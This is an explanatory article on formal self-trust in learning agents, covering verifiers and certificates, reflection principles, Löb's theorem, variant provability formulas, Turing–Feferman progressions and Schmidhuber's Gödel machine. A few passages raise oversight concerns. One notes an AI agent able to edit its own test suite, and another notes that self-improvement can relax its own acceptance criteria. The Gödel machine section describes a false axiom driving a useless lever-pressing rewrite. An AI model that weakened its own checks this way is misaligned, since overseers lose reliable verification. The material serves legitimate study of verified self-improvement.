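# Formal definitions of self-trust in learning agents: certificates, claims and internal verifiers

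## Claims, certificates and verifiers: the basic definitions

In the theory of learning agents, a system trusts itself when it accepts its own conclusions, or those of a successor it builds, without redoing the work behind them. Examples include a theorem prover that reuses a lemma it proved earlier and a program that writes its own replacement and then lets it run. The subject grew out of mathematical logic, where Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 set limits on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. From the early 2000s, researchers in artificial intelligence met the same limits when they asked how a self-modifying agent could justify relying on the next version of itself. Some kept proof as the standard of trust, while others turned to probabilities, preferences or statistical tests.

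The field has no agreed set of definitions. Authors differ in which terms they use for a concept and, more confusingly, in what they mean by the same term. This section uses working definitions chosen so that results from logic, complexity theory and machine learning can be compared.

### A verifier and its certificates

A claim is a statement that a system outputs or relies on. A certificate is a finite object offered as evidence for the claim, such as a pair of numbers or a formal proof. A verifier is a procedure V that takes a claim c and a certificate w, always halts, and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). In the language of computability, V is a total computable function, where "total" means that it returns a value on every input, nonsense included. A claim is certifiable when V accepts some certificate for it:

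c is certifiable if and only if there is a w with V(c, w) = 1.

For example, the claim that 8,051 is composite has the certificate 83 × 97. The verifier checks that both factors are whole numbers greater than 1, multiplies them, gets 8,051 and accepts. Whoever found the factors may have searched for a while or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², but the check is the same either way. If the certificate is 83 × 96, the product is 7,968 and the verifier rejects it, but this rejection is no evidence that 8,051 is prime. The claim that 8,053 is composite has no valid certificate, because 8,053 is prime, but no single run of the verifier can show that.

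Two properties connect the verifier to the truth. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, writes them in their perfect form, which in the present notation reads:

- Soundness: if c is false, then V(c, w) = 0 for every w.
- Completeness: if c is true, then V(c, w) = 1 for some w.

The factoring verifier is sound and complete for claims of the form "n is composite". A statement of completeness always has to specify which kind of true claims it covers.

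Completeness also guarantees only that a certificate exists, and finding one can be hard. The complexity class NP consists of the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a fast verifier can check. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 test cases from six such problems, each generated to have a "yes" answer and therefore an acceptable certificate. Averaged over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted certificate within the resource limits in 25 cases, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra in about 20.

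Soundness depends on the verifier's code as well as on the idea behind it. Programmers have long written "certifying algorithms", which output a witness along with each answer so that a simple checker can confirm the answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that an attempt to prove such checkers correct revealed a flaw in one from the software library LEDA. The checker handled matchings, which are sets of edges in a graph that share no endpoints, but it never tested whether the edges of the proposed matching belonged to the graph. Inferring that a claim is true because V accepted it therefore needs justification.

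### Proof systems and the box

A proof system is one kind of verifier. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a formal theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, and axioms of induction, which say that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given formula is one of them. It can also check whether a rule of inference has been applied correctly. Since a proof is a finite list of formulas, the machine always finishes checking it. Here the claims are sentences of arithmetic, the certificates are proofs, and "certifiable" means "provable".

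Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, define a proof verifier this way, except that theirs has three outputs: proof, disproof and "?". Two outputs are enough, because a disproof of a sentence is a proof of its negation.

This verifier is sound if the axioms are true of the natural numbers, as nearly every mathematician accepts they are. It is incomplete because, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof from these axioms.

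Peano arithmetic can also express facts about its own verifier. Gödel assigned a number to each symbol, formula and proof so that a machine can convert an expression to its number and back. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers. There is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the number of A, abbreviate "there is an x with Prf(x, ⌜A⌝)" as □A, and read the box as "is provable".

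Peano arithmetic can settle by calculation whether Prf holds between any two particular numbers, but it can't always settle whether □A holds. If A has a proof, Peano arithmetic proves □A, but if A has none, Peano arithmetic may not be able to prove that.

### Four grades of trust

Suppose a system reasons in a theory T, and let the box stand for provability in T. It can extend four different amounts of trust to its own verifier. From weakest to strongest they are:

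| Grade | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked certificate | Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) → A, for a particular n | If this object is a proof of A, then A |
| Consistency | ¬□⊥ | No contradiction is provable |
| Local reflection | □A → A, for each sentence A | If some proof of A exists, then A |
| Uniform reflection | ∀x (□A(x) → A(x)), for each formula A(x) | For every number x, if A is provable of x, then A holds of x |

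The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. In the last row, □A(x) means that T proves the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral for x into A. A reflection principle is any statement, made inside a system, that the things the system proves or believes are true or likely to be true.

Trusting a checked certificate requires no added axioms. Peano arithmetic proves "if n is a proof of A, then A" for each particular number n and sentence A, and Nogina (2014) gives the short argument in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*. If n is a proof of A, then A is a theorem, and the implication follows trivially. If n is not a proof of A, a finite calculation shows this, so Peano arithmetic refutes the "if" part and again proves the implication.

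That argument uses the value of n, but local reflection covers the case where the system doesn't have n. The proof may be lost, or too long to store, or another machine may have found it. The system learns only that some certificate exists and must decide whether to believe the claim. For each number n, there is a proof that if n certifies A, then A is true. But these are infinitely many separate proofs, and there need not be a single finite proof that covers them all. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves □A → A only for sentences A that it already proves.

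Uniform reflection goes further than local reflection by putting "for every x" inside one statement. Let A(x) mean that program x halts on every input, and suppose a system's policy is to run any program that comes with a proof of halting. Local reflection supplies one assumption for each program, but a derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of them. To conclude that the policy is safe for all programs at once, the system needs uniform reflection. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, gives an equivalent form: if every instance of A is provable, then A holds of every number. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, note that uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection, even over a weak base theory.

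Consistency is the case of local reflection in which A is ⊥. A consistent theory can still certify falsehoods. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic yields a theory that is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but certifies a falsehood. Consistency is all the trust a system needs, though, for claims that every number passes some easily computed test. If such a claim were false, some number would fail the test, the theory could verify this by calculation, and a proof of the claim would contradict that calculation. For these claims, as Łełyk and Nicolai also note, local and uniform reflection both amount to no more than consistency.

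Suppose a system has not checked whether n is a proof of A, but has a proof that n would pass the check. This case lies between checking a proof and only being told that one exists. To conclude A, the system needs the principle □Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) → A. Nogina shows that this principle, taken over all n and A, is exactly as strong as consistency. If n were not a proof of A, the system could also prove that it was not, and would contradict itself. Replacing the check with a proof about it therefore requires more than Peano arithmetic can justify about itself.

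The stronger grades can still be reasonable to hold, and Łełyk and Nicolai argue that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to uniform reflection for it. Their argument rests on two assumptions about commitment. The first is that if a weak base theory can prove that one theory's proofs convert efficiently into another's, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first. The second is that if a weak base theory proves that every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, then anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to the generalisation. Suppose all the checked-certificate statements for some formula are added to T as axioms. T already proves each of them, so by the first assumption the commitments do not grow. Every instance is now an axiom, so by the second assumption anyone who accepts T is committed to the generalisation, which is uniform reflection.

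The argument is valid, so a sceptic has to reject one of its two assumptions. The first is more open to objection, because the derivation relies on rewriting the list of axioms, and a sceptic could hold that a person's commitments depend on which statements they originally took as axioms.

### Internal verifiers, outside verifiers and successors

In every row of the table, the box refers to the system that does the trusting. Such a verifier is internal, meaning that it is part of the system whose claims it judges, so the system can make claims about it or alter it. An outside verifier is fixed independently of the system, which cannot alter it. Self-proving models, trained models that must convince a verifier of each answer, have an outside verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this verifier as fixed, manually specified and required to be sound against every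 prover. The guarantee about accepted answers therefore holds however unreliable the model is, and it does not require a reflection principle for the model.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts hand-crafted verifiers with learnt ones. A learnt verifier is still an outside verifier if its developers freeze it and keep it out of the system's reach.

Peano arithmetic can express claims about its verifier but cannot change it, since proving a theorem does not alter the rules of proof. An AI agent with write access to its own test suite can both make claims about its verifier and change it. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can relax the criteria for accepting changes, so guarantees established for one version of the improvement mechanism must be rechecked for the next.

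The ability to make claims about one's own verifier has a consequence that most of the impossibility results use, the diagonal lemma. For any property A of numbers that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that the system proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is true exactly when its own code number has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the full construction, which uses only substitution. Let B(x) be the formula "take formula number x, write the number x into its blank, and the resulting sentence has property A". This formula has its own number, k. Let D be B(k). Following the instruction in D means writing k into the blank of formula number k. That formula is B, so the resulting sentence is B(k), which is D.

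The lemma gives only a provable equivalence in truth value between D and the statement that D has the property, which is enough for the proofs. It doesn't show that the two have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that D is described too strongly when people say, as they often do, that it "says of itself" that it has the property. If A is "has no proof", D is Gödel's unprovable sentence.

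The claims so far have been single outputs, such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, which one check can settle. A claim about a successor, such as "this new agent is better than the current one", covers everything the new agent will go on to do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier for such claims as a total computable function V(p, q), where p is the current program and q the proposed one. A score J, which need not be computable, measures true performance. Soundness means that V(p, q) = 1 only if J(q) > J(p), and completeness means the converse. The paper calls V a certifier, although it takes only the two programs as input and no certificate. An automated verifier in this role is called a gate.

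The grades of trust also apply to successors. Suppose a successor will act on whatever its own theory S proves. Its predecessor cannot check the proofs, because the successor has not yet found them. To approve the successor in advance, the predecessor needs something like local reflection for S, "if S proves A, then A", for every sentence A that the successor might act on. To cover a whole family of actions in one statement, it needs uniform reflection. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the demand for proof and studies when a design tiles for agents that maximise expected utility. A design tiles when it persists because each agent approves successors that share it.

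### Four choices in any definition of self-trust

Any definition of self-trust must specify the kind of claim it covers. "8,051 is composite", "every program in this class halts" and "q outperforms p" place very different demands on a verifier, and a guarantee for claims of the first kind does not extend to claims of the last.

A definition has to settle what counts as a certificate. It can be a formal proof, or there can be no certificate at all, as in the certifier of Moser and colleagues. It can also be a conversation, as in an interactive proof, where the verifier asks the prover random questions and soundness allows a small chance of error. To show that two graphs differ in structure, the prover repeatedly identifies which of the two the verifier has secretly relabelled. If the graphs had the same structure, the prover could only guess. Christiano and colleagues propose heuristic arguments,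 which an estimator turns into a best guess between 0 and 1 that later arguments can overturn. For example, treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent events gives probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs exist. The further argument that one of any two consecutive numbers is even overturns this estimate.

It also matters who runs the verifier, because a procedure that is harmless as an outside check can lead to paradox once the system it evaluates can refer to it.

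The last choice is which cases the guarantee covers. Soundness in logic holds for every sentence and every proof. "Argument systems" in cryptography, according to the *State of the Art Report*, require it only against provers with limited computing power. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures completeness against the correct proofs that a reference reasoner produces, so a correct proof in an unfamiliar style may fall outside the guarantee. The definition of self-proving models requires soundness against every prover but averages the model's success in convincing the verifier over a distribution of inputs, so the model may fail on any particular input.

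## From 1931: why a proof system cannot endorse all its own proofs

Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, is that Peano arithmetic proves □A → A only for sentences A that it already proves. According to Solomon Feferman's *My route to arithmetization*, Martin Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had raised a few years earlier, whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. The theorem generalises Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. Löb's proof is short and uses only three facts about □, so it is easy to see where it might fail for a different definition of provability.

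### The three derivability conditions

Let T be Peano arithmetic, or any consistent extension of it whose axioms a machine can list, and write ⊢ A for "T proves A". The Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions are:

- D1: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A.
- D2: ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can check any given proof by calculation. D2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line, and T can prove that this always works. D3 holds because the argument for D1, which we made from outside T, can also be carried out inside it, so T proves that if A has a proof, then "A has a proof" has one too.

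Gödel only outlined a proof of his second theorem. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed one in 1939. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) credits D1 and D2 to them and D3 to Löb.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Suppose ⊢ □A → A for some sentence A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". The remaining steps are routine, and T proves every line below.

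| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | One half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | D1, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | D2, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → A) → (□□L → □A) | D2 |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 8 | □L → □A | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → A | Line 8 and the assumption □A → A |
| 10 | L | Line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
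| 11 | □L | D1, from line 10 |
| 12 | A | Lines 9 and 11 |

The derivation uses the assumption about A only at line 9, and it works whether or not A is true. A system that proved □A → A for every A, where □ means provability in that same system, would therefore prove every sentence. Together with L, this principle yields a proof of A, even though it seems only to permit believing A once a proof has been found.

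Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If H is provably equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, and so, by the theorem, T proves H.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, used the proof assistant Lean to check a proof of Löb's theorem for any formula that satisfies the three conditions. They then built the ordinary provability formula and proved that it satisfies them. They also derived □(□A → A) → □A as a theorem inside the system, so a system can prove Löb's theorem about itself. Later work on agents that accept each other uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and a related result called Payor's lemma.

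### Consistency, and what the theorem leaves alone

When A is the contradiction ⊥, □A → A becomes ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves ¬□⊥, then T proves ⊥. So a consistent T does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the theorem the same way, with 0 = 1 as the contradiction.

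This limits what T can prove about itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, formal provability is always relative to a system, and another system may well prove that T is consistent.

T also still accepts every proof it is given, since the derivation above does not affect trust in checked certificates. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows more generally that even a weak base theory proves that, for every x and every sentence A, T proves "if x is a proof of A, then A". So T can prove in advance that it will be able to accept any proof it is given, but not that every sentence with a proof is true.

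Peano arithmetic can even justify trust in some proofs without inspecting them. Feferman recounts Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 result that Peano arithmetic, and every consistent extension of it in the same language, proves the consistency of each finite subset of its axioms. Suppose W is a finite set of Peano arithmetic's axioms, A is any sentence, and we add ¬A to Peano arithmetic. The enlarged theory proves that W together with ¬A is consistent, and hence that W does not prove A. Peano arithmetic alone therefore proves "if W proves A, then A". This applies to any proof of A from W, but W must be fixed in advance. Every proof in Peano arithmetic uses only finitely many axioms, but no single proof in Peano arithmetic establishes the implication for all finite sets of its axioms at once.

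### Same theorems, different formulas

The box in the derivation can be any formula that meets the three conditions. A formula may be true of exactly the theorems of T and still fail one of the conditions, and the derivation then breaks at line 4, 5 or 7. Feferman (1960) took up this possibility in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* because he doubted that a theory has a single consistency statement, given the many ways to define its axioms. His formula and two others from the literature follow.

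| Formula | What "A is provable" means | Which condition fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostowski's | Some object is a proof of A and is not a proof of ⊥ | D2 |
| Rosser's | Some proof of A has no proof of ¬A with an equal or smaller number | D2, D3 or both |
| Feferman's | A follows from the axioms, where an axiom counts only if the axioms up to and including it are consistent | D3 |

If T is consistent, the extra clauses exclude nothing, so all three formulas hold of exactly the theorems of T. Yet for each formula, the version of "⊥ is not provable" that uses it has a proof.

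For Mostowski's formula this is immediate, since nothing both is and is not a proof of ⊥. However, T cannot prove D2 for this formula. If A and A → ⊥ were both provable in this sense, D2 would require ⊥ to be provable as well, which the definition excludes. To prove D2, T would therefore have to prove that no such pair exists.

J. Barkley Rosser used his formula to strengthen Gödel's first theorem, so that it needs only the assumption that T is consistent. To see why T proves the matching consistency statement, let n be the number of a proof of ¬⊥. T can check that none of the finitely many numbers up to n is the number of a proof of ⊥. A proof of ⊥ with a larger number would not satisfy Rosser's formula, because the proof of ¬⊥ has a smaller number. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, points out that no Rosser formula can satisfy both D2 and D3,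 since the derivation above would then apply to it. Logicians have built versions that satisfy D2 only, D3 only, or neither.

Feferman's formula changes the definition of an axiom but keeps the usual definition of a proof. An axiom counts only if the list of axioms up to and including it is consistent. A proof uses finitely many axioms, all within a consistent part of the list, so it cannot end in ⊥. The formula still lets in every real axiom, because Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. But a finite calculation can no longer confirm that an axiom counts. T has to prove that an endless search for a contradiction would find nothing, which is why D3 fails. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), the second theorem holds for every definition of the axioms in which a finite search confirms membership (a Σ₁ definition), but fails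 for some in which membership means that an endless search finds nothing (a Π₁ definition). Feferman later noticed that his exception also disappears if some fixed finite part of Peano arithmetic must be enough to recognise the axioms.

With the ordinary box, consistency is enough to ensure that when T proves that every number passes some easily computed test, the claim is true, because a proof of a false one would contradict a calculation. This argument fails for Rosser's formula because, as Kurahashi shows, no Rosser formula lets T prove that every successful finite search is provably successful. For Mostowski's formula, it fails at the last step, where the proof and the calculation have to be combined. These proofs of "consistency" therefore give T no reason to believe what it has accepted, and neither formula provides self-trust.

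Feferman's formula does better. T proves "if A is provable in Feferman's sense, then A" for every claim A of this kind, because D2 holds and the calculation that refutes a false claim uses only a few axioms, all of which count. But if another machine reports only that A has a proof from the axioms of T, T cannot prove that A is provable in Feferman's sense, because it cannot prove that the axioms in that proof count. If the report also names the axioms, T can prove that they count, but the earlier result about finite sets W already covers that case.

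### Whether these formulas still express provability

The usual objection is that such formulas do not express provability, since they match it only if T is consistent, which is the point in question. T cannot prove that Rosser's formula and the ordinary one agree about ⊥, because it would then prove its consistency in the ordinary sense too. On this view, the sentences built from such formulas only look like consistency statements, so they are not exceptions to the second theorem.

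Assessing the objection requires a test of whether a formula expresses provability, and there are several. Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, compares three. Löb's conditions describe the role that provability plays in the reasoning of a theory T. Georg Kreisel's condition is that T proves "A is provable" exactly when T proves A. Feferman's condition fixes a standard definition of proof but allows any formula for the axioms that picks out the right ones. Visser shows by example that the three are independent. Rosser's formula, for instance, meets Kreisel's condition but not Löb's.

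A defender of the unusual formulas can reply that the objection makes the theorem true by definition, because it counts a formula as expressing provability only if the formula satisfies D1 to D3, the conditions from which the theorem is derived. There are also other candidate conditions. *A note on derivability conditions* shows that D1 to D3 do not imply Hilbert and Bernays's original set, and that the original set does not imply D1 to D3. Kurahashi built Rosser formulas that satisfy the original set, and T still proves that they never hold of ⊥.

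Rosser's formula also describes a procedure that someone could run. Given A and a certificate y, the procedure checks that y proves A and that no number up to y proves ¬A. It always halts, so it is a verifier in the ordinary sense, and Rosser's formula correctly describes the verifier of any system that uses it. This seems a good answer to the charge that the formula is meaningless. But even a meaningful formula isn't a source of trust without D2 and D3, because a reasoner needs to combine its accepted claims and recognise them as accepted.

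### Willard's systems: consistency as an axiom

Dan Willard kept a formula that describes the system's real proofs and weakened the system instead. His *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes arithmetics that contain an axiom amounting to "I am consistent". The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write, as Stephen Kleene had noticed, but adding it to a strong theory such as Peano arithmetic makes the theory inconsistent.

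Willard's systems have addition and doubling as functions, but they treat multiplication only as a relation. Given three numbers, the system can check whether the third is the product of the first two, but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. It has three further kinds of axiom:

- a finite set of axioms that settles bounded calculations
- for each claim Φ that every number passes a simple test, an axiom to the effect that if some chosen theory, such as Peano arithmetic, proves Φ, then Φ
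- the self-referring axiom, that no claim of this simple kind and its negation both have proofs from all these axioms, this one included.

Proofs are semantic tableaux. A tableau starts from the negation of the sentence to be proved and branches until every branch contains a contradiction. The system has no rule for deriving B from A and A → B.

Willard's explanation for why this is safe is that numbers grow too slowly without multiplication. Doubling 2 n times gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, which takes about n binary digits to write down. Squaring 2 n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which takes about 2ⁿ digits. Gödel's argument needs a number long enough to encode its own definition, and a definition of n steps can reach such a number with multiplication but not with addition alone.

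D2 is the condition that fails. Tableau proofs of A and of A → B can be short while every tableau proof of B is enormous, and a system whose functions grow slowly cannot prove that such a long proof exists. Willard showed in 2020 that the "I am consistent" axiom makes the system inconsistent if tableaux may use "φ or not φ" as an axiom for any φ. This addition makes nothing new provable from a given set of axioms, but it causes the inconsistency by letting a proof branch on φ, so that proofs of A and of A → B combine into a proof of B little longer than the two together.

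When proofs use the ordinary rule from A and A → B to B, the second theorem applies to even weaker theories. Work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others, which Willard summarises, shows that it covers natural systems that prove every number has a successor. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, gives a weaker theory that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs and looks less contrived than earlier examples. It proves that each particular finite set built up from finite sets exists, but every finite part of the theory has a finite model, so it never proves that the numbers go on for ever. The argument about formulas also arises again for theories this weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kurt Gödel* describe Curtis Franks's view that a faithful proof predicate for a very weak arithmetic should use a computationally simpler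 notion of proof, due to Jacques Herbrand, and they treat the question as open.

Willard's systems can reasonably be said to have self-trust at the grade of consistency. The consistency statement concerns the proofs that the system produces, and it is true if the axioms of the chosen theory are true. But the system assumes this statement as an axiom, without an argument for it. The reason to think the axiom is safe comes from outside the system, from a proof in Peano arithmetic that Willard's system is consistent if the chosen theory is. Willard remarks that when the chosen theory is Peano arithmetic itself, Peano arithmetic cannot settle whether that condition holds. Willard's systems also cannot prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always returns an answer, which is a serious limitation for a system that is supposed to reason about programs.

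### Artemov's proof: consistency as a list

Sergei Artemov keeps Peano arithmetic and the ordinary definition of proof, and all three conditions hold. He changes the statement. The usual consistency sentence is "for every x, x is not a proof of ⊥". Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replaces it with the infinite list

"0 is not a proof of ⊥", "1 is not a proof of ⊥", "2 is not a proof of ⊥", and so on.

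Peano arithmetic proves each item by calculation, but Artemov also requires a "selector proof", which consists of a computable function s and one finite proof, in Peano arithmetic, that for every x, s(x) is a proof of item x.

Given a derivation d, his function s finds a bound n on the complexity of the formulas in d. Peano arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to complexity n, though by a theorem of Alfred Tarski it cannot define truth for all its sentences at once. Using the definition for n, s builds a proof that the axioms in d are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth, so every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, d does not end in 0 = 1. Derivations with more complex formulas need a larger n, so these proofs cannot be combined into one proof of the single sentence.

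Artemov argues that the list is the right statement and that the single sentence is too strong. Peano arithmetic has non-standard models, which contain "infinite" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, an infinite number satisfies the formula "x is a proof of ⊥", although it encodes no real derivation. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), his first version of the argument, claimed to vindicate Hilbert's programme of proving mathematics consistent "to some extent". The 2026 paper claims to refute the thesis that a system cannot prove its own consistency.

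Gadsby takes no side on that larger question, but proves a theorem that shows how little is needed for a selector proof to exist. For any easily computed test F, Peano arithmetic has a selector proof of F exactly when it proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then every number passes F". When F is the test "x is not a proof of ⊥", the condition becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then Peano arithmetic is consistent", which is trivially provable. A contrived selector shows the same thing. It checks whether x is a proof of ⊥. If not, it writes out the calculation that confirms this. If so, it derives "x is not a proof of ⊥" from the contradiction in x, since anything follows from a contradiction.

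Artemov rules this selector out. He requires a selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, and uses the formal version only to certify that the argument needs nothing beyond Peano arithmetic. He grants that this is an informal judgement, but says the standard view needs one too, since only an informal judgement favours the usual consistency sentence over Rosser's. That is a fair point about the word "consistency", but it doesn't change Gadsby's account of the mathematics. The method also has a limit. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that Peano arithmetic has no selector proof that Peano arithmetic plus its own consistency sentence is consistent.

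For self-trust, it matters that s needs a derivation as its input. Anyone who has a derivation can already read its last line and see whether it is ⊥. A system that is told only that a proof exists has no input for s, and to approve all future proofs in one statement, it would need the "for every x" that the list leaves out. Artemov writes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI, and this is right for derivations the system already has. Löb's theorem never ruled out trust in such checked certificates, and Artemov's result adds a single procedure that covers them all.

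### Turing and Feferman: trust from a stronger system

If T is consistent but cannot prove it, one can add "T is consistent" as a new axiom. Let T₀ be T, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with "Tₙ is consistent". *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that, by the second theorem, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before. Alan Turing introduced such progressions in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. The progressions can also add local or uniform reflection at each step. The three conditions hold throughout, but the box in the new axioms of Tₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ.

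The progression can continue past the finite stages. One can pool all their axioms into a theory T_ω, add reflection for that to get T_ω₊₁, and carry on through the infinite ordinals. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount what such progressions can prove. Turing showed that if every number passes a computable test, some progression proves this by stage ω + 1. He conjectured that progressions based on local reflection would reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this in 1962 but proved that it holds for uniform reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues show that a true sentence that begins with "for all" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers needs a progression of length at most ωⁿ + 1, and that this bound is sharp.

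These results guarantee only that some progression proves each arithmetical truth, which does not mean that a system can discover every truth by repeatedly endorsing itself. An infinite progression needs a program that lists its stages, and different programs for the same ordinal can yield different theorems. Turing uses this to prove a true claim φ. He writes the program so that, if φ had a counterexample, the axioms at stage ω would describe a theory that asserts its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The next stage includes the axiom that stage ω is consistent, so φ follows. But to know that this program lists the natural sequence of theories, and that its axioms are safe to accept, one must already know that φ is true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman himself stressed the limited epistemic significance of these results.

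Progressions provide a usable principle of the form "if that system proves A, then A", which the other constructions mostly lack, but only for earlier systems. No theory in a progression proves this principle for itself, and moving up a stage requires grounds for the new axiom that the old theory does not contain. An agent that builds its successors faces the same ordering in the opposite direction, because the theory it can vouch for is weaker than its own. This is the source of the Löbian obstacle.

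## 2003 to 2013: agents that act only on proof

A program that rewrites its own code needs self-trust because it must judge the new version before that version has run. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that accepts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed how Löb's theorem is an obstacle for such an agent when it considers building a successor that also acts on proofs.

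### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's code would increase the machine's utility, which in the standard case is its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. A rewrite may replace either program, so the proof searcher can replace itself.

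The proofs start from axioms that describe:

- how the hardware changes the machine's memory from one step to the next
- which inputs count as reward, and what each operation costs
- what the designers know about the environment
- standard mathematics, including arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of memory, including the machine's own program
- the utility function.

In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine's program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, for the same reason that some programs can print their own text.

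The searcher looks for proofs by running short programs that write them, called proof techniques, rather than by going through proofs one at a time. A proof technique can lengthen a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append this axiom" or "apply this rule to these two lines", so it can never add an invalid step. Another instruction adds an observation to the proof as a theorem. For example, if the machine reads 1001 in some part of its memory at a certain time, it may add that fact without deriving it, provided that reading the memory doesn't change its contents.

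Each proof technique starts with a probability, which is lower for longer programs. In phase i of the search, every technique w with probability P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets up to one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. If a technique w needs f(k) steps to prove a theorem of difficulty k, the searcher needs at most f(k) times a constant proportional to 1/P(w). For a technique made of 100 two-way choices, 1/P(w) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber accepts such constants in the initial searcher because the machine may later find a provably better searcher.

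### What the machine must prove before a rewrite

Before it runs a candidate rewrite, the machine has to prove a "target theorem". A single bit in memory, the switchbit, determines whether the rewrite runs. The target theorem compares the two settings of that bit at a stated time t₁:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0).

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets the bit, waits until t₁ and hands control to the rewrite. The initial program has no other way to set the bit. A relaxed version of the theorem replaces > with ≥, so the machine may change as soon as it can prove that the change does no harm.

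The right-hand side is the value of continuing to search, which includes that of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the machine has proved a target theorem, switching now is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" here only relative to what this searcher would achieve in the remaining time, so a mediocre rewrite can pass if the searcher is so slow that further searching would gain little. The machine also does not make any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

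The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not enough. Suppose an axiom about the environment wrongly states that pressing a lever always earns a reward. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine may prove that it should rewrite itself to do nothing but press the lever, after which it earns nothing. The theorem holds only if the target theorems that the machine proves are true, which is soundness for claims of that form. Schmidhuber treats the choice of axioms as part of the machine's definition and does not require the machine to prove them sound. The machine doesn't need to do so for a single rewrite, because it has a complete proof before it acts. This is trust in a checked certificate, the weakest grade of trust.

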